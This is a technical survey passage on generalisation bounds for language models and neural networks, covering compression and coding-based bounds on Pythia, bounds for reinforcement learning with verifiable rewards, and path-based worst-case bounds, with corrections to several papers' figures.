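The smoothed model gives every token a probability of at least $\alpha/V$, so its loss never exceeds $\ln(V/\alpha)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its token-wise risk is at most

$$\hat R + C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt C + \sqrt{2C} + \big(\hat R_q - \hat R\big).$$

Here $\hat R$ is the training loss of the original model and $\hat R_q$ that of the quantised one.

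- $C\ln V$ is the complexity per token times the loss of random guessing. It is the linear term $\Delta C$ of the forecasting bound, with the smoothing part taken out.
- $\Sigma\sqrt C$ measures how far the losses stray from their forecasts.
- $\sqrt{2C}$ covers the cost of smoothing.
- The last term is the quantisation gap, the increase in training loss caused by rounding the parameters.

To get a sense of scale, Finzi and colleagues take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter. Training on 20 tokens per parameter is roughly compute-optimal, meaning it gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. The complexity is $3\ln 2/20 = 0.104$, which they round up to 1/9, and $\ln V$ is about 11.

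| Term | Value in nats |
|---|---|
| $C\ln V$ | 1.22 |
| $\Sigma\sqrt C$, with $\Sigma = 0.1$ | 0.03 |
| $\sqrt{2C}$ | 0.47 |
| Quantisation gap, assumed | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.82 |

The training loss is around 2 nats, so the bound is just under 4, compared with a loss of 11 for random guessing. Without rounding $C$ and $\ln V$, the terms added to the training loss would total 1.71.

Two of these entries need correcting. The value $\Sigma = 0.1$ is lower than anything they later measured. For a model with a billion parameters, the curve they fitted to their measurements gives 0.39, which raises the second term from 0.03 to 0.13. The smoothing term, however, is larger than it has to be.

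Smoothing has two costs. It raises the training loss by at most $-\ln(1-\alpha+\alpha/V)$, and it adds $C\ln(1/\alpha)$ to the linear term because the largest possible loss is $\ln(V/\alpha)$ and not $\ln V$. More smoothing increases the first cost and reduces the second. The best choice is $\alpha \approx C/(1+C)$, or 10% in the example, and the two costs then add up to

$$(1+C)\ln(1+C) - C\ln C.$$

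Finzi and colleagues replace this expression with $\sqrt{2C}$, which is simpler and larger. At $C = 1/9$ the exact value is 0.36, while $\sqrt{2C}$ is 0.47, so the two corrections almost cancel and the total remains 1.8 nats.

The simplification matters more for small $C$. At $C = 0.001$, the exact expression gives 0.008 nats, while $\sqrt{2C}$ gives 0.045. Finzi and colleagues say the $\sqrt{2C}$ term would limit their bounds for very large models, and they suggest that a more sophisticated treatment of the unbounded loss might remove it. Keeping the exact expression in their proof already removes it, and $\Sigma\sqrt C$ is then the term that shrinks most slowly.

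### Measurements on Pythia

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the theorem on Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, because its training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. For each size they chose a checkpoint with about 20 training tokens per parameter. For the two smallest models, they interpolated between checkpoints. They quantised the weights to 4 bits with GPTQ, a standard method for rounding weights after training, and set $\delta = 0.01$. They left out the 12-billion-parameter model, which failed to quantise properly, perhaps because its checkpoint was the only one from the end of a run, where the learning rate had dropped.

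At 4 bits, $C$ is 0.139 for every model. The penalties for a billion parameters are then as follows, apart from the quantisation gap, which was a fraction of a nat:

- 1.50 nats for $C\ln V$
- 0.53 nats for smoothing, or 0.42 with the exact expression
- 0.14 nats for the variation in the losses

For the same model, Azuma's inequality with the best amount of smoothing would give a penalty of 3.5 nats, compared with 2.2 here. Most of the improvement comes from multiplying the largest possible loss by $C$ instead of $\sqrt{C/2}$, which is 0.26.

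Finzi and colleagues could not compute the training loss on every token, so they sampled 10,000 tokens with their contexts and used Hoeffding's inequality to account for the sampling error. If losses lie between 0 and 13 nats and all of $\delta$ is assigned to this step, this adds about 0.2 nats to the bound, which is more than the whole variance term. Sampling a million tokens would reduce the addition to 0.02 nats.

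The bound on the token-wise risk improves as the models grow, but much of the improvement is simply a lower training loss. The loss variation falls according to the fitted curve

$$\Sigma = 0.27 + 8337\,N^{-0.54},$$

so its contribution drops from 0.28 nats at 70 million parameters to 0.12 at 7 billion. The quantisation gap also shrinks. But $C\ln V$ and the smoothing term together stay at about 2 nats, because a fixed number of bits per parameter and a fixed number of tokens per parameter keep $C$ constant. With this method the certified gap levels off at about 2 nats, however large the model.

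The gap could shrink further only if larger models needed fewer bits per parameter. Finzi and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect this. If the loss curves sharply in only a few directions around the trained weights, coarse rounding in the other directions raises the loss only slightly. But the argument relies on a quantisation method that is too slow to run, and the effect was weak with GPTQ.

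The constant 0.27 in the fitted curve also needs some care, because $\Sigma$ depends on $C$ as well as on the model. With the largest loss $\Delta$, forecast errors $A_t$ divided by $\Delta$, and $v(x) = x - \ln(1+x)$ as before, its definition is

$$\Sigma\sqrt C = \min_{s\in K}\left\{\Delta C\,\frac{1-s}{s} + \frac{\Delta}{n}\sum_{t=1}^n\frac{v(sA_t)}{s}\right\},$$

where $K$ is a grid of numbers between 0 and 1. When $C$ is large, the best $s$ is close to 1. The first part then vanishes, and the second is approximately the mean squared forecast error divided by $2\Delta$, whatever the value of $C$. If the squared errors average 3, this approximation gives $\Sigma = 0.31$ at $C = 0.14$, close to the measured values. But it gives about 1.0 at $C = 0.01$ and 1.9 at $C = 0.001$. Any extrapolation to models with a much smaller $C$ should therefore use a larger $\Sigma$. The gap would still vanish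 as $C$ goes to zero, since $\Sigma$ is at most twice the root mean square of the forecast errors, but more slowly than the fitted constant suggests.

### Estimating the information in the weights

The number of parameters may greatly overstate how much a model has learned. At the start of training, a short program and a random seed describe all the weights, and any information the weights gain after that comes from the data. Finzi and colleagues use prequential coding to estimate how much they gain.

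In a prequential code, a sender and a receiver start with identical copies of the untrained model. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the model's predictions, which takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits for text that the model gives probability $p$. Both sides then train on that batch, so their models stay identical, and they repeat the process with the next batch. By the end, the receiver has the whole dataset and the final model. The message length is the sum of the pre-update losses, the same sum that online-to-batch conversion uses.

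As a description of the model, this message is far too long. If the pre-update loss averages 3 nats per token, then $C = 3$ and $C\ln V$ is 32 nats. Most of the message describes accidents of the text that the model never learns. Finzi and colleagues therefore subtract the length of the data when the final model encodes them. In nats, their estimate of the information in the weights is

$$\sum_{t=1}^n\big[\ell_t(h_{t-1}) - \ell_t(h_n)\big],$$

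the area between the loss curve and the final loss, where $h_t$ is the model after token $t$.

The justification uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Up to small terms, the complexity of the final model $h$ satisfies

$$K(h) = K(X,h) - K(X\mid h),$$

where $X$ is the dataset. The prequential message is an upper bound on $K(X,h)$. To get an upper bound on $K(h)$, one must subtract a lower bound on $K(X\mid h)$, the length of the shortest program that produces the data from the model. But the code length of the data under the final model is an upper bound on it, because a cleverer program might be shorter. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a strict lower bound, although they still write the result as an inequality. It is only an estimate, so the generalisation bounds they compute from it are estimates too.

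As an extreme example of how the estimate can fail, suppose a model trains on random tokens with tiny steps. Its predictions stay almost uniform, the loss curve is flat, and the estimate is close to zero. But the last digits of the weights depend on the tokens, so an exact description of the weights can take many bits. A rounded copy of the weights would have a short description and give almost the same predictions, so the estimate may be reasonable for some nearby model even when it is wrong for $h$.

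The attraction of the estimate is how it scales. In the usual scaling law, the part of the loss that depends on the amount of data is $Bn^{-\beta}$, for constants $B$ and $\beta$. The area above the final loss is then approximately

$$\sum_{t=1}^n Bt^{-\beta} - n\cdot Bn^{-\beta} \approx \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,B\,n^{1-\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.37$, the information grows like $n^{0.63}$, so the information per token falls like $n^{-0.37}$. If the scaling law continues to hold, $C$ goes to zero even though the number of tokens per parameter stays constant.

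For the Pythia models, Finzi and colleagues fitted the estimate as $6\times10^5\,N^{0.5\pm0.1}$. Over the range they tested, this is larger than the size of a 4-bit model. At a billion parameters it is 19 bits per parameter, if the fit is in bits. They expect the estimate to equal the 4-bit size at about 20 billion parameters in one passage and about 30 billion in another. Setting $6\times10^5\sqrt N$ equal to $4N$ gives 22 billion. But varying the exponent from 0.4 to 0.6, with the value at a billion parameters held fixed, moves the crossing from 13 to 49 billion, so the fit is too uncertain to show which figure is right.

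### A valid code for the training process

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, July 2026) replaced the estimate with a real code. The encoded model is a student that learns from a teacher, which trains on real text as usual. At each step, the student generates candidate batches from its own predictions, using random numbers that the receiver also has. The sender picks one candidate by a rule that makes the choice a random draw from the teacher's distribution, and transmits only its position in the list. Both sides then train the student on that batch, so the receiver never needs the teacher or the real text.

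The length of each message is close to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between teacher and student, so when the two agree, the sender transmits almost nothing, however unpredictable the text is. Suppose the student gives heads a probability of 1/2 and the teacher gives it 3/4. Sending 1,000 particular coin tosses using the student's predictions takes 1,000 bits. Sending enough information for the receiver to produce tosses that look like random draws from the teacher takes about 189 bits, plus a small overhead.

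Qiu and colleagues report a code length of around one bit per parameter for compute-optimal language models. The table below compares the descriptions for a model with a billion parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000, trained on 20 billion tokens. The figures are approximate and come from models trained on different text.

| Description of the model | Bits per parameter | $C$ | $C\ln V$ | $\sqrt{2C}$ |
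|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prequential code, at 3 nats per token | 87 | 3 | 32 | 2.4 |
| Prequential estimate (not a valid code) | 19 | 0.66 | 7.1 | 1.1 |
| 4-bit quantisation | 4 | 0.14 | 1.5 | 0.53 |
| Requential code | 1 | 0.035 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Qiu and colleagues used their code length in the theorem of Finzi and colleagues and tested models with up to a billion parameters. For compute-optimal models, the bounds were tighter than those from 4-bit quantisation, even when they assumed that quantisation does no damage to the model. The code length per parameter also fell as the models grew, apart from the smallest ones. $C$ therefore shrinks with scale over the range they tested, as the prequential estimate suggested, but this result rests on a valid code. The claim that the gap vanishes for ever larger models is still an extrapolation.

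Their smallest reported gap, 0.26 nats for a model with 247 million parameters, is for text split into single characters. There are only 96 possible characters, so random guessing gives a loss of 4.6 nats, compared with 11 for ordinary tokens, and the gaps for the two kinds of text are not comparable.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity (2026)*, which measures how much structure a dataset contains, compares both methods on several groups of datasets. The prequential estimate was typically larger than the requential code length, and the two were well correlated. So in practice, the missing lower bound on $K(X\mid h)$ may have caused less error than the bits the prequential method wastes.

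No one could send these messages in practice, because the sender would have to search through roughly $2^m$ candidates to produce a message of $m$ bits. At one bit per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens in batches of half a million, would need messages of about 26,000 bits each. But the generalisation bound only requires that a short code exists. Qiu and colleagues therefore train the student directly on samples from the teacher, which gives the same distribution of students without any search, and add up the divergences.

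The actual code length is random, and its deviation from the sum of the conditional expected lengths is a martingale. Individual messages have no maximum length, so Freedman's inequality does not apply directly. Qiu and colleagues instead bound the variance of each message and use Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the deviation to ten standard deviations at 99% confidence. In a run with 100 million parameters, ten standard deviations came to less than 1% of the code length.

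The guarantee covers only the student, not the teacher that trained on real text. The code also grows with every step, even if the student later forgets what it learned, which makes the bound pessimistic for long runs. When Qiu and colleagues trained for many passes over 100 million tokens, the best bound came after about one pass. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, described earlier, the best number of passes over a fixed dataset ranged from 4 to 15. The bound correctly predicts that overfitting builds up gradually but would be a poor guide to when to stop training.

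### Reinforcement learning on independent prompts

The bounds described so far apply to pretraining. After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for instance by running the model's code against tests. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) treats each prompt, rather than each token, as a step. The prompts are drawn independently, so Hoeffding's inequality and a code-length prior are enough to prove a bound that covers new prompts from the same distribution.

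Sampling complicates the analysis because the reward for a prompt is random even when the model is fixed. Zhu and colleagues separate this randomness from the model with the Gumbel-max trick. They draw a random number for every possible token in advance, add it to the model's score for that token, and pick the token with the highest total. This gives the same distribution of answers as ordinary sampling, but makes each answer a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the model, so the union bound over models applies as usual.

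The description has to cover only the update, because the pretrained model is fixed beforehand. Zhu and colleagues train a teacher with reinforcement learning, using an ordinary low-rank update to Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They then train a student to imitate the teacher while changing only 3,984 numbers, and round each number to one of five levels. The compressed updates take up 0.4 to 1 kilobyte, and the students keep 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy.

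With $m$ prompts, an update of $L$ bits and 64 answers per prompt, the true accuracy is lower than the observed accuracy by at most

$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{64}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2 + 2\ln L + \ln(3/\delta)}{2m}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2\times 4096}} .$$

The last term allows for measuring the accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 training prompts. For $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives the following penalties:

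| Task | Prompts | Update, bits | Penalty, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

Even after these deductions, the certified accuracy is 9 to 51 points higher than the original model's accuracy. The mathematics update has about 59 prompts for every bit of its description. In pretraining, a compute-optimal model at one bit per parameter has 20 tokens per bit, but only one document for every 50 bits if documents are 1,000 tokens long. Prompt-level guarantees are possible here because reinforcement learning can improve accuracy this much with such a small change to the model.

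The guarantee holds only if the pretrained model is independent of the prompts. The datasets include public collections older than Qwen3.5. If its pretraining text contained problems from these collections, the starting model already depends on the sample, which the theorem doesn't account for.

Zhu and colleagues propose such bounds as a check before a company deploys a specialised model, but setting aside some prompts works better for that purpose. With 4,096 held-out prompts, Hoeffding's inequality gives a penalty of only 1.9 points at the same $\delta$. This method needs no compression, so the developer could certify the more accurate teacher. The compression bound instead shows that an update of less than a kilobyte can hold most of what the teacher learned, and that an update this small cannot have memorised the answers to hundreds of thousands of prompts.

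## Worst-case bounds over the set of visited models

A compression bound covers every model with a short enough description, although a training run visits only a few thousand of them. Another family of bounds considers only the visited models. The training set is a fixed collection of $n$ independent examples, which the run may reuse for any number of passes, and the aim is to bound the largest generalisation gap along the path,

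$$\max_{1\le t\le T}\big[R(w_t) - \hat R(w_t)\big].$$

Such a bound covers the last model, and also any checkpoint that an engineer picks after looking at the training losses.

### Why a count of the visited models is not enough

Suppose a run on 50,000 examples visits 5,000 models, with $\Delta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$. A union bound over these models is invalid on the training data, because it requires a list of models fixed before the data are drawn, and the training data determine which models the run visits. If applied anyway, it would put every gap below 0.011, yet the memorising spam filter could jump straight to its look-up table and visit a single model, whose gap is close to 1. The union bound is valid on 10,000 validation examples, where it shows that no visited model's population risk exceeds its validation loss by more than 0.026.

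To repair the argument for the training set, we need to measure how strongly the path depends on the data. Let $S$ be the training set, $W$ the set of visited models, and $S'$ a fresh training set that is independent of $W$. The total mutual information is

$$I = \log\,\sup_A \frac{\Pr[(S,W)\in A]}{\Pr[(S',W)\in A]},$$

where $A$ ranges over all events. No event is more than $e^I$ times as probable for the actual pair as for the independent pair. For the independent pair the union bound is valid, so

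$$\Pr\Big[\max_t\big(R(w_t)-\hat R(w_t)\big)\ge\varepsilon\Big] \le e^I\,T\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/\Delta^2}, \qquad \varepsilon = \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln T + I + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The second formula is the value of $\varepsilon$ that makes the right-hand side equal to $\delta$. Leroux and colleagues use the same template to organise the whole family of bounds. The square root contains a measure of the visited set's complexity (here $\ln T$), a term for the set's dependence on the data, and $\log(1/\delta)$, all divided by $n$.

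### A set with one model

If the set contains only the final model, $\ln T$ is zero and the bound depends entirely on $I$. With 50,000 examples, the bound stays below 0.1 only if $I$ is at most about 995 nats, or 1,400 bits.

If a deterministic algorithm can return $N$ different models, at least one of them has probability $1/N$ or less, so the ratio in the definition of $I$ is at least $N$. Then $I$ is at least $\ln N$, and the bound is no better than a union bound over all $N$ models. Random choices during training can lower $I$ if they let different datasets lead to the same model.

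Considering the whole path never lowers $I$, because the path includes the final model. The template therefore only moves the penalty for covering all possible models into a term that is harder to calculate.

### PAC-Bayes on random sets

The published bounds start from a 2024 theorem by Dupuis and colleagues, which Leroux and colleagues describe. It extends PAC-Bayes from single models to sets of models. The prior $P$ is now a distribution over sets, fixed before the data arrive, and $Q_S$ is the distribution of the visited set given the training data. For any $\lambda > 0$ fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

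$$\max_t\big[R(w_t)-\hat R(w_t)\big] \le 2\,\mathrm{Rad}(W) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\log\frac{dQ_S}{dP}(W) + \log\frac1\delta\right) + \frac{9\lambda\Delta^2}{8n}.$$

The Rademacher complexity $\mathrm{Rad}(W)$ is computed by giving each training example a random sign, finding the visited model whose losses correlate best with the signs, and averaging that correlation over all choices of signs. It is zero for a single model and at most $\Delta\sqrt{2\ln T/n}$ for $T$ models.

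The logarithm of the density ratio varies from run to run, which makes it hard to choose $\lambda$ in advance. One solution is to use the distribution of paths, averaged over all possible training sets, as the prior. The log ratio then never exceeds $I$, and the best fixed $\lambda$ turns the last two terms into $3\Delta\sqrt{(I+\log(1/\delta))/(2n)}$.

### Four ways to measure a path

The term $\ln T$ is the same for 5,000 nearly identical models as for 5,000 very different ones, and it is infinite for a path in continuous time. The alternatives use distances between models. Suppose each model has one parameter and a run visits six models, with parameter values 0, 0.1, 0.2, 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The table compares this clustered path with six models spaced evenly between 0 and 5.2.

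| Measure | Clustered | Evenly spaced |
|---|---|---|
| Covering number at radius 0.1 | 2 | 6 |
| Fractal dimension | 0 | 0 |
| Spanning tree, total length | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Spanning tree, sum of square roots of lengths | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Positive magnitude at scale 1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |

The covering number is the size of the smallest covering net of the path, with the radius as the chosen distance.

The fractal dimension is the Minkowski dimension, introduced earlier with covering nets. It is 1 for a straight line and 2 for the path of a particle in Brownian motion, even in a space with a billion dimensions. That makes it attractive for large networks, but any finite set of models has dimension 0, because its covering number stops growing once each model has its own ball. Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues therefore object in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization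 Algorithms* (2024) that the fractal bounds do not apply to the finite runs on which researchers had tested them.

A minimum spanning tree connects all the models with lines of the smallest total length. The weighted length $E_\alpha$ is the sum of these line lengths, each raised to the power $\alpha$. With one parameter, $E_\alpha$ can reveal the clusters if $\alpha$ is less than 1, but not if $\alpha = 1$, because it is then the distance between the two outermost models.

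Positive magnitude estimates the effective number of distinct models at a scale $s$. Each model $a$ has a weight $b(a)$, chosen so that for every model $w$ in the set, the sum of $e^{-s\|w-a\|}\,b(a)$ over all $a$ equals 1. Positive magnitude is the sum of the positive weights. Two models each have a weight near 1 when they are far apart and near 1/2 when they nearly coincide. For the clustered path, positive magnitude rises from 1.03 at $s = 0.01$ to almost 6 at $s = 100$.

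### The spanning-tree bound

Andreeva and colleagues prove that, if no gradient is longer than $G$, then for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\max_t\big[R(w_t)-\hat R(w_t)\big] \le 2\Delta\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1+K_\alpha E_\alpha)}{n}} + \frac{2\Delta}{\sqrt n} + 3\Delta\sqrt{\frac{I+\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}, \qquad K_\alpha = 2\left(\frac{2G\sqrt n}{\Delta}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

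The proof covers the path with balls of radius $\Delta/(G\sqrt n)$. Replacing a model by the centre of its ball changes its loss by at most $\Delta/\sqrt n$, which produces the middle term. A tree that joins many well-separated models must be long, so a short tree limits the number of balls to $1 + K_\alpha E_\alpha$. The theorem also allows other distances, such as the average difference between two models' losses on the training examples. A companion theorem uses positive magnitude in place of $E_\alpha$.

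For a single model the tree has no lines, so the first term vanishes and the bound again depends on $I$ alone. For $T$ models and $\alpha = 0$, $E_0$ is the number of lines, $T-1$, and the first logarithm is close to $\ln(2T)$.

The geometry cannot improve the numerical guarantee for any realistic run. With $n = 50{,}000$, $\Delta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the last two terms of the spanning-tree bound add up to 0.029 even if $I$ is zero. The simple formula with $\ln T$ gives 0.011 for 5,000 models under the same assumption. At this $\delta$, the spanning-tree bound could be smaller only if the run visited more than about $10^{35}$ models. Its advantage is theoretical, since a bound based on the number of models is useless for a path with infinitely many points.

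### What the experiments measured

Andreeva and colleagues tested whether their measures rank training runs correctly. They continued training already trained vision transformers and graph networks for 5,000 steps with 36 combinations of learning rate and batch size. They then computed Kendall's rank correlation between each measure and the gap, which is 1 if the two always rank runs in the same order and $-1$ if they always rank them in opposite orders.

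For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with distances based on training losses, the coefficient was 0.86 for tree length, 0.85 for positive magnitude, and 0.61 for an earlier measure, an estimate of fractal dimension. When only the batch size varied, the coefficient was 0.67 for tree length and $-0.67$ for the dimension estimate. With distances between parameter vectors instead, the coefficient for tree length was $-0.31$ when only the batch size varied, so runs with longer trees tended to have smaller gaps.

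These results show that path geometry can help predict which settings generalise better. They don't provide a numerical guarantee for any run, because nobody computed $I$. Andreeva and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are not fully computable because of $I$.

### Why the information term is out of reach

Computing $I$ would require the probability of every possible path under every possible training set, but a training run provides only one path, in a space with millions or billions of dimensions.

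For ordinary SGD, $I$ can also be infinite. From a fixed starting point, each dataset leads to only finitely many paths, one for each order of the batches. If the data take continuous values, different datasets typically lead to different paths, so a path can identify its dataset almost exactly. Rounding on a computer makes $I$ finite, but it may still be enormous. According to Leroux and colleagues, researchers can control terms like $I$ analytically for continuous Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise throughout training, but have no usable bound for the optimisers used in practice.

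### Trajectory stability

Tuci, Bastian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, replace $I$ with a stability condition on the whole path. The condition concerns two runs that use the same random choices but differ in $J$ of the $n$ training examples. For any rule that picks a model from the first path, the second path must contain a matching model, possibly from a different step. On any given example, the two models' losses may differ by at most $J\gamma$ on average over the random choices.

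The proof divides the training set into blocks of $J$ examples. Replacing one block with fresh data produces a path that is independent of the original block. The union bound over $T$ models is then valid on that block, although it has only $J$ examples to work with. The replacement adds at most $2J\gamma$, and the result is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_t\big(R(w_t)-\hat R(w_t)\big)\Big] \le 2\Delta\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{J}} + 2J\gamma .$$

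A larger block reduces the sampling error but increases the error from the replacement. The best $J$ is proportional to $\gamma^{-2/3}$, which makes the bound of order $\gamma^{1/3}$. Even if $\gamma$ shrinks like $1/n$, the bound shrinks only like $n^{-1/3}$. For a single model the first term disappears, and $J = 1$ gives $2\gamma$, twice the classical stability bound. Tuci and colleagues also prove versions with tree length and positive magnitude, but their numerical results use $\ln T$.

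They estimated $\gamma$ by replacing 50 training examples and retraining, in runs of 500 steps. For one vision transformer, the estimate was 0.00047 and the computed bound on the error-rate gap was 104 percentage points, while the measured gap was about 10. The bound is loose partly because their formula for the best $J$ mistakenly contains $(\ln T)^{-1/3}$ instead of $(\ln T)^{1/3}$. With blocks of 250 examples instead of 50, the bound falls to 68 points. Their tightest bound, for a graph network, falls from 48 to 35 points, while the measured gap is 4.6.

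Even the corrected figures are estimates, because the theorem requires a $\gamma$ that is valid for every dataset and every possible example. Tuci and colleagues averaged over a few hundred examples and acknowledge that their estimate is optimistic. With error rates, the difference between their estimate and the required $\gamma$ could be large, since a tiny change in the parameters can flip the prediction on a borderline example.

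The provable values of $\gamma$ are much weaker. They come from summing the stability parameters of all the models on the path. For smooth convex losses, the sum is of order $T^2/n$. Ignoring constants, this reaches 1 after about 224 steps with 50,000 examples. Leroux and colleagues recommend the stability bounds for Adam, but Tuci and colleagues prove stability only for SGD and estimate it for the Adam runs in their experiments.

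### A kernel built from the path

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel*, use the path to bound the gap of one model, the one that training reaches at a preset time. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Its training time $\tau$ corresponds to the step size multiplied by the number of steps. For two examples $z$ and $z'$, the loss path kernel is

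$$k(z,z') = \int_0^\tau \big\langle\nabla\ell(w_t,z),\nabla\ell(w_t,z')\big\rangle\,dt .$$

The kernel $k(z,z_i)$ is large if the gradients of the loss on $z$ and $z_i$ usually point the same way, so that reducing the loss on one example also reduces it on the other. By the chain rule, the final loss on any example $z$ is its initial loss minus the average of $k(z,z_i)$ over the training set. Classical bounds for kernel methods therefore apply, except that the kernel depends on the data. Chen and colleagues use stability to show that different training sets lead to similar kernels.

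For losses between 0 and 1, the gap is at most $\Gamma + \epsilon + 3\sqrt{\ln(4n/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where

$$\Gamma = \frac2n\sqrt{\hat R(w_0)-\hat R(w_\tau)}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\int_0^\tau\|\nabla\ell(w_t,z_i)\|^2\,dt} .$$

Training that quickly reaches small gradients therefore has a small $\Gamma$. Suppose 4,000 examples have gradients of length 1 throughout, the training loss falls by 0.25, and $\tau = 10$. Then $\Gamma$ is 0.05, and the last term is 0.13 for $\delta = 0.01$. The remainder $\epsilon$ is harder to estimate. For non-convex losses it is of order $\sqrt{\tau/n}$ in long runs, which is also 0.05 here if we ignore constants.

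In their experiments, Chen and colleagues report only $\Gamma$. It followed the measured gap closely for a two-layer network trained on 4,000 images of cats and dogs, and it rose when they replaced more of the labels with random ones. An older bound based on the size of the weights gave about 12,557 for the same network. They also computed $\Gamma$ for a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained with SGD. But the remainder in their theorem for random batches is of order $\tau/\sqrt n$, where each batch counts as one unit of time. On the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, this remainder reaches 1 after about 224 batches, again ignoring constants, so $\Gamma$ alone is not a guaranteed bound on the gap for a run of ordinary length.

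### Noise that exists only in the proof

Information-theoretic bounds usually apply to the expected gap of the final model. The basic version is proportional to $\sqrt{I_1/n}$, where $I_1$ is the ordinary mutual information between the final model and the training set. $I_1$ averages over outcomes, whereas $I$ takes the worst case, but $I_1$ can also be infinite for SGD. Neu and colleagues avoided this in 2021 by adding Gaussian noise to an imaginary copy of the path. The noise hides details of the data, which makes the information finite. The bound needs a second term for the difference in loss between the noisy copy and the actual model. This term is small if the loss is flat around the final model, meaning it changes little when the parameters move.

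Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, found that a later version of this bound can rise when the actual gap falls, as it did when they reduced the batch size for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their remedy is to let the added perturbation depend on the outcome of the run, including the final weights and the training data. Suppose half of all runs end in a place that is flat only from north to south, and the other half in one that is flat only from east to west. Any noise direction chosen in advance is wrong half the time, but one chosen after the run can always follow the flat direction.

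The new bound is small when the final weights of independently trained models differ mainly along flat directions. Peng and colleagues report that it follows the actual generalisation gap as the batch size changes and exceeds it by only a few percentage points. For gradient descent on convex problems with bounded gradients and parameters, the same technique gives a bound that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, whereas earlier information-theoretic bounds did not shrink as $n$ grew.

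However, these bounds concern only the expected gap, in which positive and negative gaps can cancel. Evaluating them also requires several training runs and an estimate of the curvature of the population risk, which nobody can compute from the training set alone.

### Comparison with the martingale approach

| Approach | Data | What it bounds | What remains unknown | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
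| Freedman's inequality along one pass | fresh at every step | average risk of the visited models | nothing, if forecasts replace the variance | probability $1-\delta$ |
| Andreeva and colleagues | fixed set, any reuse | largest gap on the path | $I$ and the gradient limit | probability $1-\delta$ |
| Tuci and colleagues | fixed set, any reuse | largest gap on the path | $\gamma$ | expected value |
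| Chen and colleagues | fixed set, gradient flow | gap at a preset time | constants in the remainder | probability $1-\delta$ |
| Peng and colleagues | fixed set, any reuse | gap of the final model | spread of the final weights, population curvature | expected value |

All five approaches need a bounded loss or a similar condition on its tails. The martingale approach needs no smoothness or stability.

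The other bounds still contain an unknown term when the run makes only one pass. For a one-pass run over 50,000 examples, one per step, with losses between 0 and 1, the range-only martingale bound puts the average risk at most 0.0068 above the average pre-update loss. The spanning-tree bound for the same run still contains the unknown term $I$, because the final model depends on the data even if the run uses each example only once. If someone could show that $I$ was small, the spanning-tree bound would rule out a large gap for the last model, which no bound on the average can do.
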